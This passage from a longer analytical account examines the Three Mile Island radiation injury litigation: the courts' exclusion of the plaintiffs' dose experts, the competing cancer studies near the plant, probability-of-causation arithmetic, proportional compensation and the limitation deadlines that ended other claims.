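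Rambo thought Gunckel's visual inspections had little to do with the Brookhaven research, which she understood to be about cells. The Third Circuit disagreed, because Gunckel had examined the trees at Brookhaven daily and had considered other causes of the damage, and because a method is not unreliable just because it is new. His former collaborator had said in 1962 that a plant's outward appearance shows very little about what harmed it, but the judges thought a jury could weigh that. They still upheld the exclusion of his testimony because doses of 300 to 1,000 rem would have killed so many people that his conclusion could not be right.

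This is hard to reconcile with the usual rule that a Daubert hearing is about methods, not conclusions. The judges relied on a 1997 Supreme Court decision, *General Electric v. Joiner*, which lets a court reject an opinion if the gap between it and the data is too great. A judge who dislikes an expert's answer could abuse *Joiner*, but its use here seems justified because the prediction of mass deaths was easy to check and plainly false.

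Shevchenko, a Russian radiation geneticist, had studied trees around Chernobyl and at other contaminated sites. Rambo was willing to let him tell a jury that the trees near Three Mile Island looked similar, but excluded his dose estimates because he kept changing his method when the companies criticised it. The appeal court thought the method was clear enough and that a jury could consider the changes, but it rejected his estimates for the same reason as Gunckel's.

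The tree-ring study by Kozubov, a Russian forestry scientist, did not meet the requirements of his own method. He measured cores from 35 spruces and 14 pines near the plant, along with others for comparison, and found that growth in the spruces had slowed in 1979 and sped up in 1980. Rainfall, temperature and sunlight also affect growth, so at Chernobyl he had checked the rings against needles, seeds and shoots. Nobody did this at Three Mile Island, and Kozubov testified that he would not attribute the changes to radiation based on the rings alone. His formula also required a measure of how strongly the local trees reacted to a known dose, which he did not have.

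### Chromosomes fifteen years later

The most promising technique was to look for damaged chromosomes. Radiation can break chromosomes, and the pieces sometimes rejoin into a dicentric, an abnormal chromosome with two centromeres instead of one. Scientists can estimate doses as low as about 10 rad by counting dicentrics in white blood cells, so the technique suited the doses the plaintiffs needed to prove.

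Galina Snigiryova, who ran a chromosome laboratory in Moscow, examined blood from 29 residents chosen by the plaintiffs' lawyers. She found dicentric chromosomes in 19 of them, and an average rate ten times that of a comparison group from Moscow. Shevchenko converted her counts into doses.

The residents gave their blood in 1994 and 1995, but cells with dicentrics gradually disappear. Published estimates of their half-life range from 130 days to three years. After fifteen years, one cell in 32 would remain under the longest estimate and practically none under the shortest. Shevchenko compensated by multiplying the counts, first by 6 to 8, later by 5, and finally by 2 to 3. He did not explain the changes or adjust the doses to match.

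A newer test avoids the problem by detecting translocations, which are chromosome pieces that have swapped places and stay in the blood for many years. Snigiryova and Shevchenko agreed that this test was better after such a long delay. Shevchenko also accepted that he needed the ratio between the two kinds of damage to calculate a dose and did not know it. The plaintiffs later tried to introduce results from the newer test, but Rambo excluded them because of the missed deadlines.

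The appeal judges said that whether to admit the dicentric dose estimates was a difficult question. They said the fifteen-year gap alone might not have justified excluding the estimates, but the gap and the experts' concessions together did. Rambo had allowed Shevchenko to tell a jury about the chromosome damage, but not about the size of the dose.

### Blood counts and an 18-point score

Other experts looked for signs that radiation had weakened residents' immune systems. Olga Tarasenko, a Russian immunologist, found that 19 residents had greater immune deficits than people from a village contaminated by a Soviet nuclear accident. Her first report mentioned that antibiotics, aspirin, cancer and other illnesses can accompany such deficits. She later said she had ruled these out, but she had relied only on health summaries that employees of the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote after interviewing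 the residents. She had neither examined the residents nor read their medical records, so Rambo excluded her evidence, and the appeal court agreed.

Molholt, a toxicologist, first tried to calculate doses from low counts of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The plaintiffs withdrew that method during the hearings. He also offered a scoring system to decide whether radiation had caused each plaintiff's tumour. A plaintiff could receive up to three points for each of these:

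- closeness to the plant and time spent downwind
- symptoms during the accident, such as nausea, reddened skin or a metallic taste
- damaged trees nearby
- a weakened immune system
- youth at the time of diagnosis
- a suitable delay between the accident and the diagnosis

The maximum score was 18, and Molholt treated 9 as the boundary for probable causation. All the test plaintiffs scored 10 or more. He was inconsistent about how he had weighted the criteria, saying in his report that they did not count equally but at the hearing that in general they did. He added that for a plaintiff on the boundary he would reach into his "basket of tricks" for another factor, such as damaged chromosomes.

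Even with fixed weights, the score could not have replaced a dose estimate. A young person who lived near the plant and became ill after the right number of years could score nine points without receiving any radiation. Giving points for damaged trees and weak immunity also assumed that radiation had caused both, which the plaintiffs had to prove.

### Groups chosen after the cancers appeared

Theodor Sterling, a statistician and epidemiologist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, calculated cancer rates for several local groups. Ten of 69 women at a garment factory had developed cancer, as had at least six of 1,991 pupils from four Harrisburg schools. Both numbers were higher than he would have expected from the general population.

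But two consultants for the plaintiffs had chosen the groups and given Sterling the data, already knowing that some members had cancer. The groups included some of the test plaintiffs. Cancers are unevenly distributed by chance, so anyone who searches a large area for a workplace or school with many cases will eventually find one. For a fair test, researchers have to define the groups before looking at who is ill. Otherwise, Sterling's calculations could be correct and still show nothing about radiation.

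Sigmund Zakrzewski, a biochemist, reviewed ten cases and attributed all the tumours to the accident. He relied on summary sheets from the plaintiffs' lawyers and on the work of Gunckel, Shevchenko, Tarasenko and Molholt. Once their evidence was excluded, his opinion had little support.

Crawford-Brown, a specialist in radiation exposure at the University of North Carolina, was supposed to combine the work of the plaintiffs' experts, and the plaintiffs described him as a kind of chairperson for the group. He concluded that the findings were consistent with doses above 100 rem, provided that radiation had caused them and that his colleagues had calculated the doses correctly, but he had not checked either assumption.

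Several weak pieces of evidence can be persuasive together if they are independent. Crawford-Brown explained that he usually judged how much confidence each piece deserved before combining them, but he didn't do so here. That analysis might have answered the complaint that a court should not examine each expert in isolation. It might not have helped much, though, because the evidence was far from independent. Zakrzewski and Molholt had both drawn on the tree studies, and the lawyers or their consultants had selected or supplied much of the data.

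### Wing's study and the missing source term

Steven Wing, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, gave the strongest evidence that the court admitted. He reanalysed data from an earlier study of cancer near the plant and found larger increases in the areas where the plume was thought to have gone. Rambo considered this "only marginally scientifically reliable", but decided that was enough to admit most of it.

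Judge Rambo excluded the part of Wing's testimony about lung cancer, because the disease usually takes years to appear and his data ended in 1985, six years after the accident. Wing put the minimum delay at four to eight years, using research on uranium miners. A defence expert put it at ten to fifteen. The appeal court held that Rambo was wrong to choose between them, because a jury should decide which of two qualified experts to believe.

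The error made no difference to the result. Wing began by assuming that doses were much higher than the official estimates. He admitted at the hearing that, if the official doses were right, he could not attribute the extra cancers to the accident. The plaintiffs therefore needed another witness to establish high doses, and none of those remaining could.

By June 1996 the plaintiffs had four witnesses left on dose. Vergeiner could testify about the weather, Shevchenko about damaged trees and chromosomes, and Wing about his cancer figures. Lochbaum could testify about a blowout only if the others supplied evidence of a large release. They did not, and Rambo also found Lochbaum's testimony too equivocal to support a verdict. She granted summary judgment because the evidence included no usable source term and no estimate of any plaintiff's dose.

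Wing's findings would not have shown that any particular plaintiff received 10 rem, but they were arguably evidence of high doses. If cancer rose most where the plume went, a large release should be at least somewhat more believable. However, Crawford-Brown, the plaintiffs' own specialist, testified that he had never heard of anyone using cancer rates to estimate a dose.

On 2 November 1999 the Third Circuit upheld the judgment against the ten test plaintiffs. The plaintiffs did not argue that they should survive summary judgment if their experts' evidence remained excluded, so the appeal depended on Rambo's rulings about those experts. The appeal judges reviewed most of those rulings only for an abuse of discretion, so they could uphold a decision they might not have made themselves.

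### Whether the result was fair

The plaintiffs had good reason to complain about their burden of proof. Residents did not carry dosimeters. The utility or the state ran the instruments around the plant, and the companies' reconstruction of the accident relied on the plant's own records. If a narrow plume had passed between the monitors, the people under it would have found that very hard to prove.

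The free body scans did not fill this gap, because a cloud of xenon can irradiate people from outside as it passes and leave almost nothing in their bodies to detect later. The scans were useful evidence against a large release of iodine or caesium, which Webb's theory also included, but they provided much less evidence about xenon.

Delay also hurt the plaintiffs' case, because the most useful biological evidence had largely gone before any judge considered it. Most plaintiffs sued in 1985 or 1986, when dicentrics had been disappearing from their blood for six years or more. Another eight years passed before Snigiryova received the first samples.

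But these problems don't account for most of the exclusions. The missing records didn't require Molholt to change his weights, and the companies didn't prevent Sterling from defining his groups properly. Armentrout ignored a laboratory result that contradicted him. Kozubov, Snigiryova and Shevchenko all described checks that their methods needed but nobody had done.

Rambo was not especially strict. She admitted Wing's study despite serious doubts, let Lochbaum replace Webb and accepted many late reports. The Third Circuit noted in *In re TMI Litigation* (2000), an order amending its earlier opinion, that her hearings had lasted almost five weeks. It said a plaintiff is not entitled to keep trying new methods until one passes.

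A more worrying sign is that the appeal court found fault with the district judge's analysis of Gunckel, Shevchenko, Kozubov and Wing but still upheld the judgment. For the first two, it did so because the doses they estimated were impossibly high. That objection would not have worked against a careful estimate of 20 or 30 rem, a dose that need not have made anybody visibly ill, but no expert produced such an estimate.

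Summary judgment was therefore the right result on this evidence, but it did not establish that every plaintiff had received a tiny dose. The dosimeters, samples and plant data make a dose of 10 rem very unlikely. However, the plaintiffs bore the risk of whatever the instruments had missed, even though they had no control over where the instruments were placed.

### Dose in the Apollo case

The same court returned to these problems in *McMunn v. Babcock & Wilcox Power Generation Group, Inc* (2017). More than seventy people with over a dozen kinds of cancer had sued over a uranium fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, which operated from about 1953 to 1983. Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the Three Mile Island reactor, bought the plant in 1971. The plant released uranium in normal operation, and a 1972 company memorandum recorded a federal regulator's comment that the plant's operator had been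 the worst offender against the rules over the years.

The plaintiffs' medical expert, James Melius, wrote about a page on each test plaintiff. He considered some other possible causes of their cancers, such as smoking, and concluded that radiation from Three Mile Island had contributed significantly. He did not estimate anyone's dose. He assumed that people who lived or worked nearby had received a substantial amount, and agreed that even one millirem above background would count as substantial, a threshold met by the average person within fifty miles of the plant.

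The trial judge at first admitted this evidence, reasoning that the company had monitored its releases so poorly that a numerical dose might be more speculative than a general judgement. Later he granted summary judgment because the plaintiffs had no dose estimates. The plaintiffs complained that the two rulings contradicted each other. The Third Circuit agreed that they appeared to, but upheld the second.

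Chief Judge Smith's opinion for the court left open whether every plaintiff must provide a number for their dose. While the appeal was pending, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court had confirmed in *Rost v. Ford Motor Co.* that asbestos victims could prove causation by showing frequent, regular and close exposure. Smith doubted that this test applied to radiation but did not decide the question. Melius had failed even that test because he had no evidence of how much contact any individual had with the uranium, so a jury would have had to guess which of the seventy cancers came from the plant.

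The plaintiffs also asked the court to let a jury infer that the data missing from the company's poor records would have helped the plaintiffs' case. This would address the main unfairness in the Three Mile Island cases, where the people with the least information had to prove the dose. Smith rejected the request because the plaintiffs had barely developed the argument, but said that such an inference might be appropriate if plaintiffs in another case argued for it better.

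McKee, who had written the 1999 opinion, agreed with the result but wrote separately to call the law "simply inadequate" for radiation claims. He said it placed an almost insurmountable burden on plaintiffs. Radiation causes cancers that are also common without it, unlike asbestos, which causes mesothelioma, a cancer that rarely occurs otherwise. Another judge joined McKee's opinion, so two of the three judges on the panel that rejected the claims thought the law needed to change.

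McKee discussed several alternatives, including a presidential commission's 1990 suggestion that, after a catastrophic nuclear accident, people with cancer should receive full compensation if the probability that radiation caused it was at least 50 per cent, and partial compensation down to 20 per cent. This would have helped a plaintiff who could prove a moderate dose, but not the ten at Three Mile Island unless they could establish doses far above the official ones.

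He preferred the approach a federal judge in Utah took in *Allen v. United States*, a 1984 case about fallout from nuclear weapons tests. Under that approach, plaintiffs can show that a defendant negligently put an identifiable group at greater risk, that they belonged to the group, and that they developed an illness radiation can cause. If enough other facts connect the illness to the release, a jury may find causation unless the defendant persuades it otherwise. An appeals court reversed the *Allen* decision on other grounds.

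The Utah approach might have got some of the Three Mile Island plaintiffs to a jury, since they lived near the plant, had relevant illnesses and could cite Wing's cancer figures. The companies would then have needed to persuade the jury that the doses were too small to matter. The companies would probably have won with Daniel's calculations, the dosimeter readings and the environmental samples.

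## What the health studies could and could not show

The cancer figures that Steven Wing presented for the test plaintiffs came from data that other epidemiologists had already collected and interpreted differently. Several teams have looked for extra illness among people who lived near the plant, and most found little that they could attribute to radiation. If the official doses were right, the expected effect was far too small for these studies to detect.

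### The first large study

After residents found a cluster of cancer deaths in a survey, the Public Health Fund asked a team led from Columbia University to investigate. *Cancer near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant* (Hatch, Beyea and colleagues, 1990) tested whether cancer was more common where the wind had carried the plant's releases. The team divided the area within ten miles, where 159,684 people lived, into 69 tracts and used hospital records to identify 5,493 cancers diagnosed between 1975 and 1985.

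Because nobody had measured the dose in each tract, the researchers modelled wind and terrain to estimate which tracts had received more of the release, and checked the model against dosimeters outside the plant. The model gave doses on a relative scale, from 0 to 1,665 units, with no conversion to rem. For the dose itself, they cited specialists' estimates, which averaged 0.1 to 0.25 millisieverts (10 to 25 millirem) for people living near the plant.

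The researchers concentrated on leukaemia and childhood cancers, which they thought radiation was most likely to cause. *Cancer near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant* reports no association between the accident's releases and either adult leukaemia or childhood cancers as a group. Childhood leukaemia seemed more common in the exposed tracts, but there were only four cases. Non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and lung cancer did increase with estimated exposure, with odds ratios of 2.0 and 1.75 respectively. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is roughly how many times more common the disease is at higher exposure.

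The lung cancer result was hard to interpret because the researchers could adjust only indirectly for smoking. Lung cancer was also more common in areas with higher natural background radiation and in areas reached by the plant's routine emissions.

A second paper, *Cancer rates after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident* (Hatch, Wallenstein and colleagues, 1991), used distance from the plant as a rough measure of stress. It found an odds ratio for cancer of 1.4 for people living closest to the plant after the accident, which fell to 1.2 after adjusting for the higher rates that already existed there. The increase appeared in 1982, lasted another year and then declined. The paper's radiation model did not explain it.

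The researchers offered two possible explanations for the rise in cancer diagnoses. Stress might promote cancer, though scientists are unsure that it does. Alternatively, worried residents may have seen their doctors more often, and the doctors found tumours sooner. Earlier diagnosis fits the timing well, since it produces a temporary rise followed by a fall.

Radiation fits the timing less well because a cancer becomes detectable only after a delay, called latency. *Study Protocol for Radiation Exposure and Cancer Risk Assessment*, a plan for research around Taiwan's nuclear plants, assumes a latency of two years for leukaemia and ten for solid tumours. On that assumption, data ending in 1985 could show extra leukaemia but hardly any extra solid tumours. The Columbia team's failure to find a clear effect is therefore weak evidence that the accident caused no solid cancers later.

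### Wing's reanalysis

In *A reevaluation of cancer incidence near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant* (1997), Wing, Richardson and colleagues used the same tracts and relative doses as the earlier team. They dropped 1975, when that team had probably missed some cases, and removed duplicate records from 1981 to 1985. They also adjusted for the pattern of cancer before the accident, so that they would not attribute cancers to the plume in a tract where people had always smoked heavily.

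Allowing two years for latency, they found that each 100 units on the dose scale was associated with about 2 per cent more cancer overall, 8 per cent more lung cancer and 12 per cent more leukaemia. Only the lung cancer result was statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. When they also adjusted for social and economic differences between tracts, the estimates rose to about 3, 10 and 14 per cent, and the result for all cancers combined also became significant.

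*A Re-Analysis of Cancer Incidence Near the Three Mile Island Nuclear Plant*, a shorter account by Wing, Richardson and colleagues, gives the raw counts. In the tracts with an estimated exposure of at least 800 units, doctors diagnosed 112 cancers from 1981 to 1985, about one and a half times the expected number. In the tracts with no estimated exposure, they diagnosed 62, two-thirds of the expected number. Lung cancer rose through all nine dose groups, from 0.43 to 2.34 times the expected number.

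The original team was unimpressed by the reanalysis. In *Comments on "A reevaluation of cancer incidence near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant"*, Hatch, Susser and Beyea (1997) pointed out that when Wing's team repeated the original analysis, the figures matched "within rounding error". They said that they too had found positive associations for all cancers combined, lung cancer and adult leukaemia; the disagreement was about what these associations meant. Their 1990 abstract had reported no association for adult leukaemia, so they presumably meant a weak one.

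### Why the two teams disagreed

Hatch's team initially doubted there was any effect but accepted that the monitors might have missed a large release. Late in the study, they examined dosimeter readings from outside the plant and decided that the official estimates were about right. Doses that small could not have produced the pattern they found, so they looked for other causes.

Wing's team treated the size of the dose as an open question. Residents had reported reddened skin, hair loss and vomiting at the time of the accident, and the Russian chromosome tests suggested doses of 600 to 900 milligrays (about 60 to 90 rem for gamma rays). If people had received that much, extra cancers would be expected downwind, so the cancers could count as evidence that the doses had been high.

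Wing had a good argument against the first approach, which takes the official doses as given. Wing, Richardson and Hoffmann (2010), in *Cancer Risks near Nuclear Facilities*, calculated that the expected relative risk at those doses was under 1.0005, or fewer than five extra cancers for every 10,000 that would have occurred anyway. The Columbia study counted 5,493 cancers, so the accident would have added fewer than three, while chance alone would typically move the total by about 74 in either direction. Researchers who accept the official doses therefore cannot conclude that the accident caused cancer, whatever they find.

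But this doesn't make Wing's reading correct. The dosimeters were separate evidence about the dose, and Hatch's team had used them to test the official estimates. The evidence for a high dose was much weaker, consisting mainly of remembered symptoms and the chromosome tests from 29 residents, whose dose estimates the court excluded. One of Wing's co-authors, Crawford-Brown, had told the court that he had never heard of anyone inferring a dose from cancer rates.

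Hatch and colleagues also objected that Wing's team had chosen its hypothesis after the first results were known but had not widened its margins of error to allow for this. They further objected that the team had left out childhood cancer, a main concern of the original study.

The two teams also argued about a 1986 order by Judge Rambo. As quoted by Wing and colleagues, it barred worst-case dose estimates unless they implied less than 0.01 health effects, and required an analyst chosen by the insurers' lawyers to approve the scope of the dose work. Wing and colleagues questioned whether the low doses came from the physical evidence or from the order. Hatch and colleagues replied that the court had put no limits on their exposure model, and that they had agreed only to avoid upper-limit calculations, which they considered unsuitable for an epidemiological study. The order looks bad, but neither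 team's associations depended on it, because both used the relative scale.

Other explanations for Wing's pattern are not entirely satisfying either. Worry about the accident could have led to earlier diagnosis, but people upwind of the plant had as much reason to worry as people downwind. Smoking could explain the result only if smoking habits changed after the accident in a way that matched the plume's path. The researchers also assigned each patient to a tract by address at diagnosis, so someone who arrived in 1984 counted as exposed in 1979, but that kind of error usually hides a real effect.

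The speed of the increase is a bigger problem for Wing, because lung cancer normally takes much longer to develop after radiation exposure. Wing's team suggested that radiation had weakened people's immune systems, which can raise cancer rates within months or a few years. That explanation again requires high doses, so it is no stronger than the evidence that people received them.

### Following the same people for twenty years

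Within months of the accident, the Pennsylvania Department of Health interviewed more than 93 per cent of the people living within five miles. It asked them about smoking, jobs, earlier radiation treatment and travel in and out of the area over the ten days after the accident. Researchers could therefore estimate a dose for each person and follow people who moved away. The department's studies, covering deaths to 1985 and cancer diagnoses to 1988, found no link between either and dose.

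Evelyn Talbott, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, then led two studies of deaths among 32,135 of these residents. Their average likely dose was about 0.1 millisieverts, and their average maximum dose was about 0.25. The highest likely dose was 1.7 millisieverts, somewhat above the official maximum for any individual but below the study's figure for a year's background radiation.

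The first study, published in 2000, covered deaths up to 1992. Cancer deaths were 100 per cent of the number expected from rates in three surrounding counties for men, and 101 per cent for women. But women's risk of dying from breast cancer rose with their likely dose.

The second study continued to the end of 1998 and counted 5,516 deaths among the white residents, who made up about 97 per cent of the group. Cancer deaths were 104 per cent of the expected number for men and 100 per cent for women, and neither figure differed significantly from that of the surrounding counties. The earlier trend linking breast cancer to likely dose had disappeared. Deaths from all causes were 8 per cent higher than expected for men and 17 per cent higher for women, mostly because of heart disease. According to ScienceBlog's *20 years laters, no significant cancer increase in Three Mile Island residents* (2002),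 the journal put the paper online on 1 November 2002, the month before the last injury claims ended.

The researchers were still worried by one finding, that men in the two groups with the highest maximum doses were about two and a half times as likely to die of blood and lymphatic cancers as men in the lowest group. The same analysis showed no such relationship with likely dose, which should be the better measure. Talbott's team also made many comparisons without adjusting for the number of them, so a few were bound to look significant by chance. Heart disease deaths, for instance, were significantly less common among people with higher doses. The accident is unlikely to have protected people from heart disease, and the cancer result may also be due to chance.

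Leukaemia in men appears again in *Cancer incidence among residents of the Three Mile Island accident area* (2011), which covers diagnoses among 21,494 adults from the same population between 1982 and 1995. Overall cancer risk did not rise with dose. Men's leukaemia risk rose by 36 per cent for each 0.1 millisieverts of likely dose, but women's did not.

A rise that steep is very difficult to reconcile with other research, because it implies an excess relative risk of about 3,600 per sievert, over a hundred times the estimate for childhood leukaemia after Chernobyl. Either the true doses were far higher than estimated, or the result came from chance or some other difference between the men. The absence of a similar rise in women makes chance more likely.

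These studies could show very little about children. Only ten people who were under 18 at the time of the accident had died of cancer by the end of 1998, too few for any analysis by dose.

### Thyroid cancer

Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid, and young children are especially vulnerable, so thyroid cancer is an obvious disease to check. But the plant released little iodine. *Airborne Radioiodine*, a 2026 review, puts the release at about 15 curies and the thyroid dose of the most exposed people within ten kilometres at 0.07 to 2 millisieverts. Death counts miss most thyroid cancers because fewer than 10 per cent of patients die of the disease. Talbott's team found one death, along with nine diagnoses by 1996.

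Thyroid cancer became more common in York and Lancaster counties in the 1990s, but not in neighbouring Dauphin County, where the plant is. *Thyroid cancer characteristics in the population surrounding three mile island* (2012) reports no significant difference in incidence between people near the plant and the rest of Pennsylvania. Doctors had diagnosed the local cancers earlier and found them less aggressive, as one would expect if people near the plant had more check-ups.

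A later study, *Altered Molecular Profile in Thyroid Cancers* (Goldenberg, Russo and colleagues, 2017), took a more promising approach by looking for genetic differences between tumours. Thyroid cancers caused by radiation are less likely than others to contain certain single-letter changes in their DNA. Penn State, where Goldenberg works, reports that local tumours shifted towards the radiation pattern about seven years after the accident and later shifted back.

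The plaintiffs' central problem is showing which tumours the accident caused, and this genetic marker of radiation is not reliable enough to solve it. It appears at different rates in the two kinds of tumour, so its absence only changes the odds that radiation was the cause. The study also had just 44 patients, spread over decades. Goldenberg told the public broadcaster WHYY, for *Thyroid cancer study re-ignites debate over Three Mile Island accident’s health effects*, that the finding was a correlation and did not prove that the accident caused the cancers.

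The 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor in England released far more iodine than the Three Mile Island accident. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* follows people born in the surrounding county between 1950 and 1958. From 1981 to 2020, there were no thyroid cancers among those from the most contaminated area, and the rate in the next most contaminated area was 0.79 times that in the rest of the county. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate increase, but they make a large effect from Three Mile Island's iodine harder to believe.

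Recent research has turned mostly to plants in normal operation. *Residential proximity to nuclear power plants and cancer incidence in Massachusetts, USA*, published in December 2025, reports higher rates of many cancers among people living closer to plants. It relies on distance, although Wing and colleagues had warned in 2010 that distance is a poor substitute for dose. It provides no evidence about the 1979 accident.

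### The probability of causation

After surgery for thyroid cancer, a woman who had lived half a mile from the plant as a baby wrote to the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety specialists. She had read that the dose was under 1 millisievert and wondered whether it could have caused her illness. Studies of groups can provide only a probability that radiation caused a particular person's cancer.

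The calculation starts with the excess relative risk, or ERR, which is the extra risk from an exposure divided by the risk without it. The probability of causation is:

$$PC = \frac{ERR}{1 + ERR}$$

If 100 people in a group would have developed cancer anyway and radiation adds 20 more cases, the excess relative risk (ERR) is 0.2. Radiation caused 20 of the 120 cancers, so the probability that it caused any particular one is about 17 per cent. That probability passes a "more likely than not" test only if the ERR is greater than 1, meaning that the exposure more than doubled the risk.

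If risk rises in proportion to dose, the excess relative risk (ERR) is the dose multiplied by a risk coefficient. Wing and colleagues cite a coefficient of 32.4 per gray for childhood leukaemia after Chernobyl. For gamma rays, a gray is practically the same as a sievert. For cancer in general, their relative risk of less than 1.0005 at doses up to 0.25 millisieverts implies a coefficient below 2 per sievert.

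The Kemeny Commission's projection of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among 325,000, combined with the average dose of 0.014 millisieverts for people within fifty miles, implies a much lower figure of about 0.15 per sievert. The table shows what each coefficient means for a plaintiff.

| Dose | Cancer in general, low estimate (0.15 per sievert) | Cancer in general, upper bound (2 per sievert) | Childhood leukaemia (32.4 per sievert) |
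|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisievert (0.1 rem) | 0.015% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 100 millisieverts (10 rem) | 1.5% | 17% | 76% |
| 1 sievert (100 rem) | 13% | 67% | 97% |
| Dose at which the probability reaches 50% | 6.7 sieverts | 0.5 sieverts | 31 millisieverts |

At 1 millisievert, slightly more than the official maximum, every plaintiff would fail. At 10 rem, the dose the test plaintiffs tried to prove, a typical adult with cancer would fail by a wide margin, but a child with leukaemia could win. Children are more sensitive to radiation, and leukaemia is rare among them, so a few extra cases are a large relative increase. Even the child's case is uncertain, because the Chernobyl estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.8 to 84, which puts the probability that a 10 rem dose caused the leukaemia between 47 and 89 per cent.

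On the low estimate, an adult would need a dose of 6.7 sieverts to reach a 50 per cent probability of causation, and a whole-body dose that high would probably be fatal within weeks. This figure is rough, because a coefficient derived from tiny doses may understate the risk at large ones. Still, an adult with a common cancer might need a dose close to the level that causes radiation sickness before a court could find causation from statistics alone.

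A few researchers still argue that doses were that high. *Radiobiological shot noise explains Three Mile Island biodosimetry*, a 2020 paper, accepts that gamma doses were no higher than a year's background radiation but defends biological evidence of exposures near 1,000 millisieverts. On the figures above, even if an adult with a typical cancer had received that dose, the probability that it caused the cancer would be between 13 and 67 per cent.

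The same arithmetic provides a check on Wing's results. Relative to the expected numbers, cancer was about 2.2 times as common in his most exposed tracts as in the unexposed ones. If radiation caused the whole difference, the average dose in the most exposed tracts was at least 0.6 sieverts, or 60 rem. That is more than two thousand times the official estimate of the average dose. Judging by the area's overall cancer rate, some 5,000 people lived in those tracts, and an average that high would almost certainly have put some of them above 100 rem, where visible illness begins. A smaller release could explain only a small part of the difference.

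The formula favours defendants because it counts only additional cancers. If radiation also caused some people to develop cancer years earlier than they otherwise would have, it harmed them too, but their cancers may not appear in the excess. The true probability of causation could then be higher than the formula gives, and data on groups cannot show by how much.

### A real harm that nobody can prove

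The President's Commission projected that the accident would cause 0.7 cancer deaths, which is an average over possible outcomes. If that projection is right, there is about an even chance that the accident caused at least one fatal cancer. The commission noted that the estimate of 325,000 cancer deaths expected anyway could be off by 1,000 in either direction, and that no statistical method would ever detect fewer than ten extra deaths.

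The probability that the accident caused any given one of the 325,000 fatal cancers is about 1 in 460,000. The company might have killed someone, but a lawsuit over any of these deaths would fail, and each of those rulings would almost certainly be correct.

### Paying in proportion to the probability

One response is to pay each claimant a share of their losses equal to the probability of causation. Somebody with a 17 per cent probability and $1 million in losses would receive $170,000. In the Apollo case, Judge McKee discussed a limited version of this proposal, with partial payments starting at 20 per cent.

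The argument for proportional compensation is strongest for moderate doses. Suppose one company's release increases cancer by 50 per cent in a large population. The company has caused a third of the cancers there but owes nothing, because no individual can show that the release more likely than not caused their cancer. If another company's release increases cancer by 150 per cent, it has caused 60 per cent of the cancers but must pay for all of them. Under proportional compensation, each company would pay for about as much harm as it caused, and a company could no longer escape liability by spreading a moderate risk over many people.

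The main objection to proportional payments is that they give practically everyone the wrong amount. A person whose cancer came from the release would recover only part of their losses, and a person whose cancer had nothing to do with it would receive money from a company that did them no harm. Negligence law normally requires proof that this defendant injured this plaintiff. Defenders can reply that the existing rule also leads to mistakes, and that when those mistakes all favour companies, companies have too little reason to be careful. That is a good reply if the aim is deterrence, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks courts exist to correct particular wrongs.

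Proportional payments would also have done little for the people near Three Mile Island. Each claimant would still have needed a credible estimate of their dose, which the test plaintiffs could not provide. At 1 millisievert, a person with $1 million in losses would have received only about $2,000, even using the upper-bound coefficient. Two thousand such claimants would have received $4 million in total, one-seventh of the $28 million that insurers had spent on expenses by the end of 1997. A minimum of 20 per cent would keep out such small claims, but it would also exclude claims for a typical adult cancer at doses below about 125 millisieverts. That would rule out everyone whose dose was near the official estimates.

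Damages based on projected cancers would not make a company pay for the disaster it narrowly avoided. If a court valued each death at $10 million, the commission's projection of 0.7 fatal cancers would put the expected cost at $7 million. That is a fair price for the radiation that escaped, but it does not cover what could have happened if the molten fuel had broken through the reactor vessel.

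## Deadlines, test cases and the end of the other two thousand claims

Pennsylvania gave an injured person two years to sue, a limit that protects defendants from old claims whose evidence has decayed. But a solid tumour caused by radiation may take ten years to appear. If the two years had run from March 1979, most people whose cancers came from the accident would have lost the right to sue before they fell ill.

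Pennsylvania's courts dealt with this problem through the discovery rule, which starts the two years only when a person knows, or reasonably should know, that they have an injury and that somebody else's conduct caused it. New injury suits could therefore be filed long after the accident. The Third Circuit mentions one filed on 7 June 1996, seventeen years later. *Three Mile Island Unit 2*, another chronology by the local campaign group TMI Alert, dates Judge Rambo's summary judgment against the existing plaintiffs to three days before that filing.

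The same exposure can cause more than one illness. Pennsylvania's two-year deadline for suing originally ran from the first illness, so somebody who developed a minor condition in 1980 might have had to sue by 1982 over a cancer that appeared in 1990. A state appeals court changed this in a 1992 asbestos case, *Marinari v. Asbestos Corp.*, by giving a separate later illness its own two years. The new rule suits radiation claims much better, but a company can't be sure for decades that the claims against it are over.

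### The forty-two who sued in Mississippi

The discovery rule didn't help people who waited too long after a diagnosis. In 1985, almost six years after the accident, forty-two plaintiffs filed claims in Pennsylvania and in Mississippi's state and federal courts. Their lawyers later conceded that they chose Mississippi for its six-year limitation period.

The Pennsylvania claims failed first. A county court found in 1987 that the plaintiffs had known of their injuries for more than two years before suing. The plaintiffs argued that they had not known the accident caused those injuries, and that the companies had concealed how serious it was. The court replied that the accident was well known and that investigators had published plenty of information about it. The notice of the 1981 economic settlement, sent to households within 25 miles, had also told people with injury claims to start their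 own lawsuits.

The filing deadline was demanding for people with possible radiation injuries. Plaintiffs had to sue once they had good reason to suspect that the accident had caused their injuries, but they needed far stronger evidence to win.

The plaintiffs filed the Mississippi suits on time, but the 1988 amendments to the Price-Anderson Act later put the suits under Pennsylvania law. Rambo held that Pennsylvania's two-year deadline therefore applied and dismissed them in 1993.

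In 1996 a divided Third Circuit agreed in *In re TMI*. Judge Scirica reasoned that Congress wanted every suit over an accident to have the same result wherever the plaintiff filed it, which required a single deadline. The plaintiffs objected that taking away a properly filed suit violated due process. Scirica replied that an injury claim is not a vested right until a court has given final judgment, so Congress needed only a rational reason to change the law, and equal treatment of people hurt by the same accident was such a reason.

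The plaintiffs also relied on old Pennsylvania cases that gave people a grace period when the legislature shortened a deadline. Scirica doubted that the state's courts would extend the grace period to Pennsylvanians who had missed the deadline at home and then sued elsewhere.

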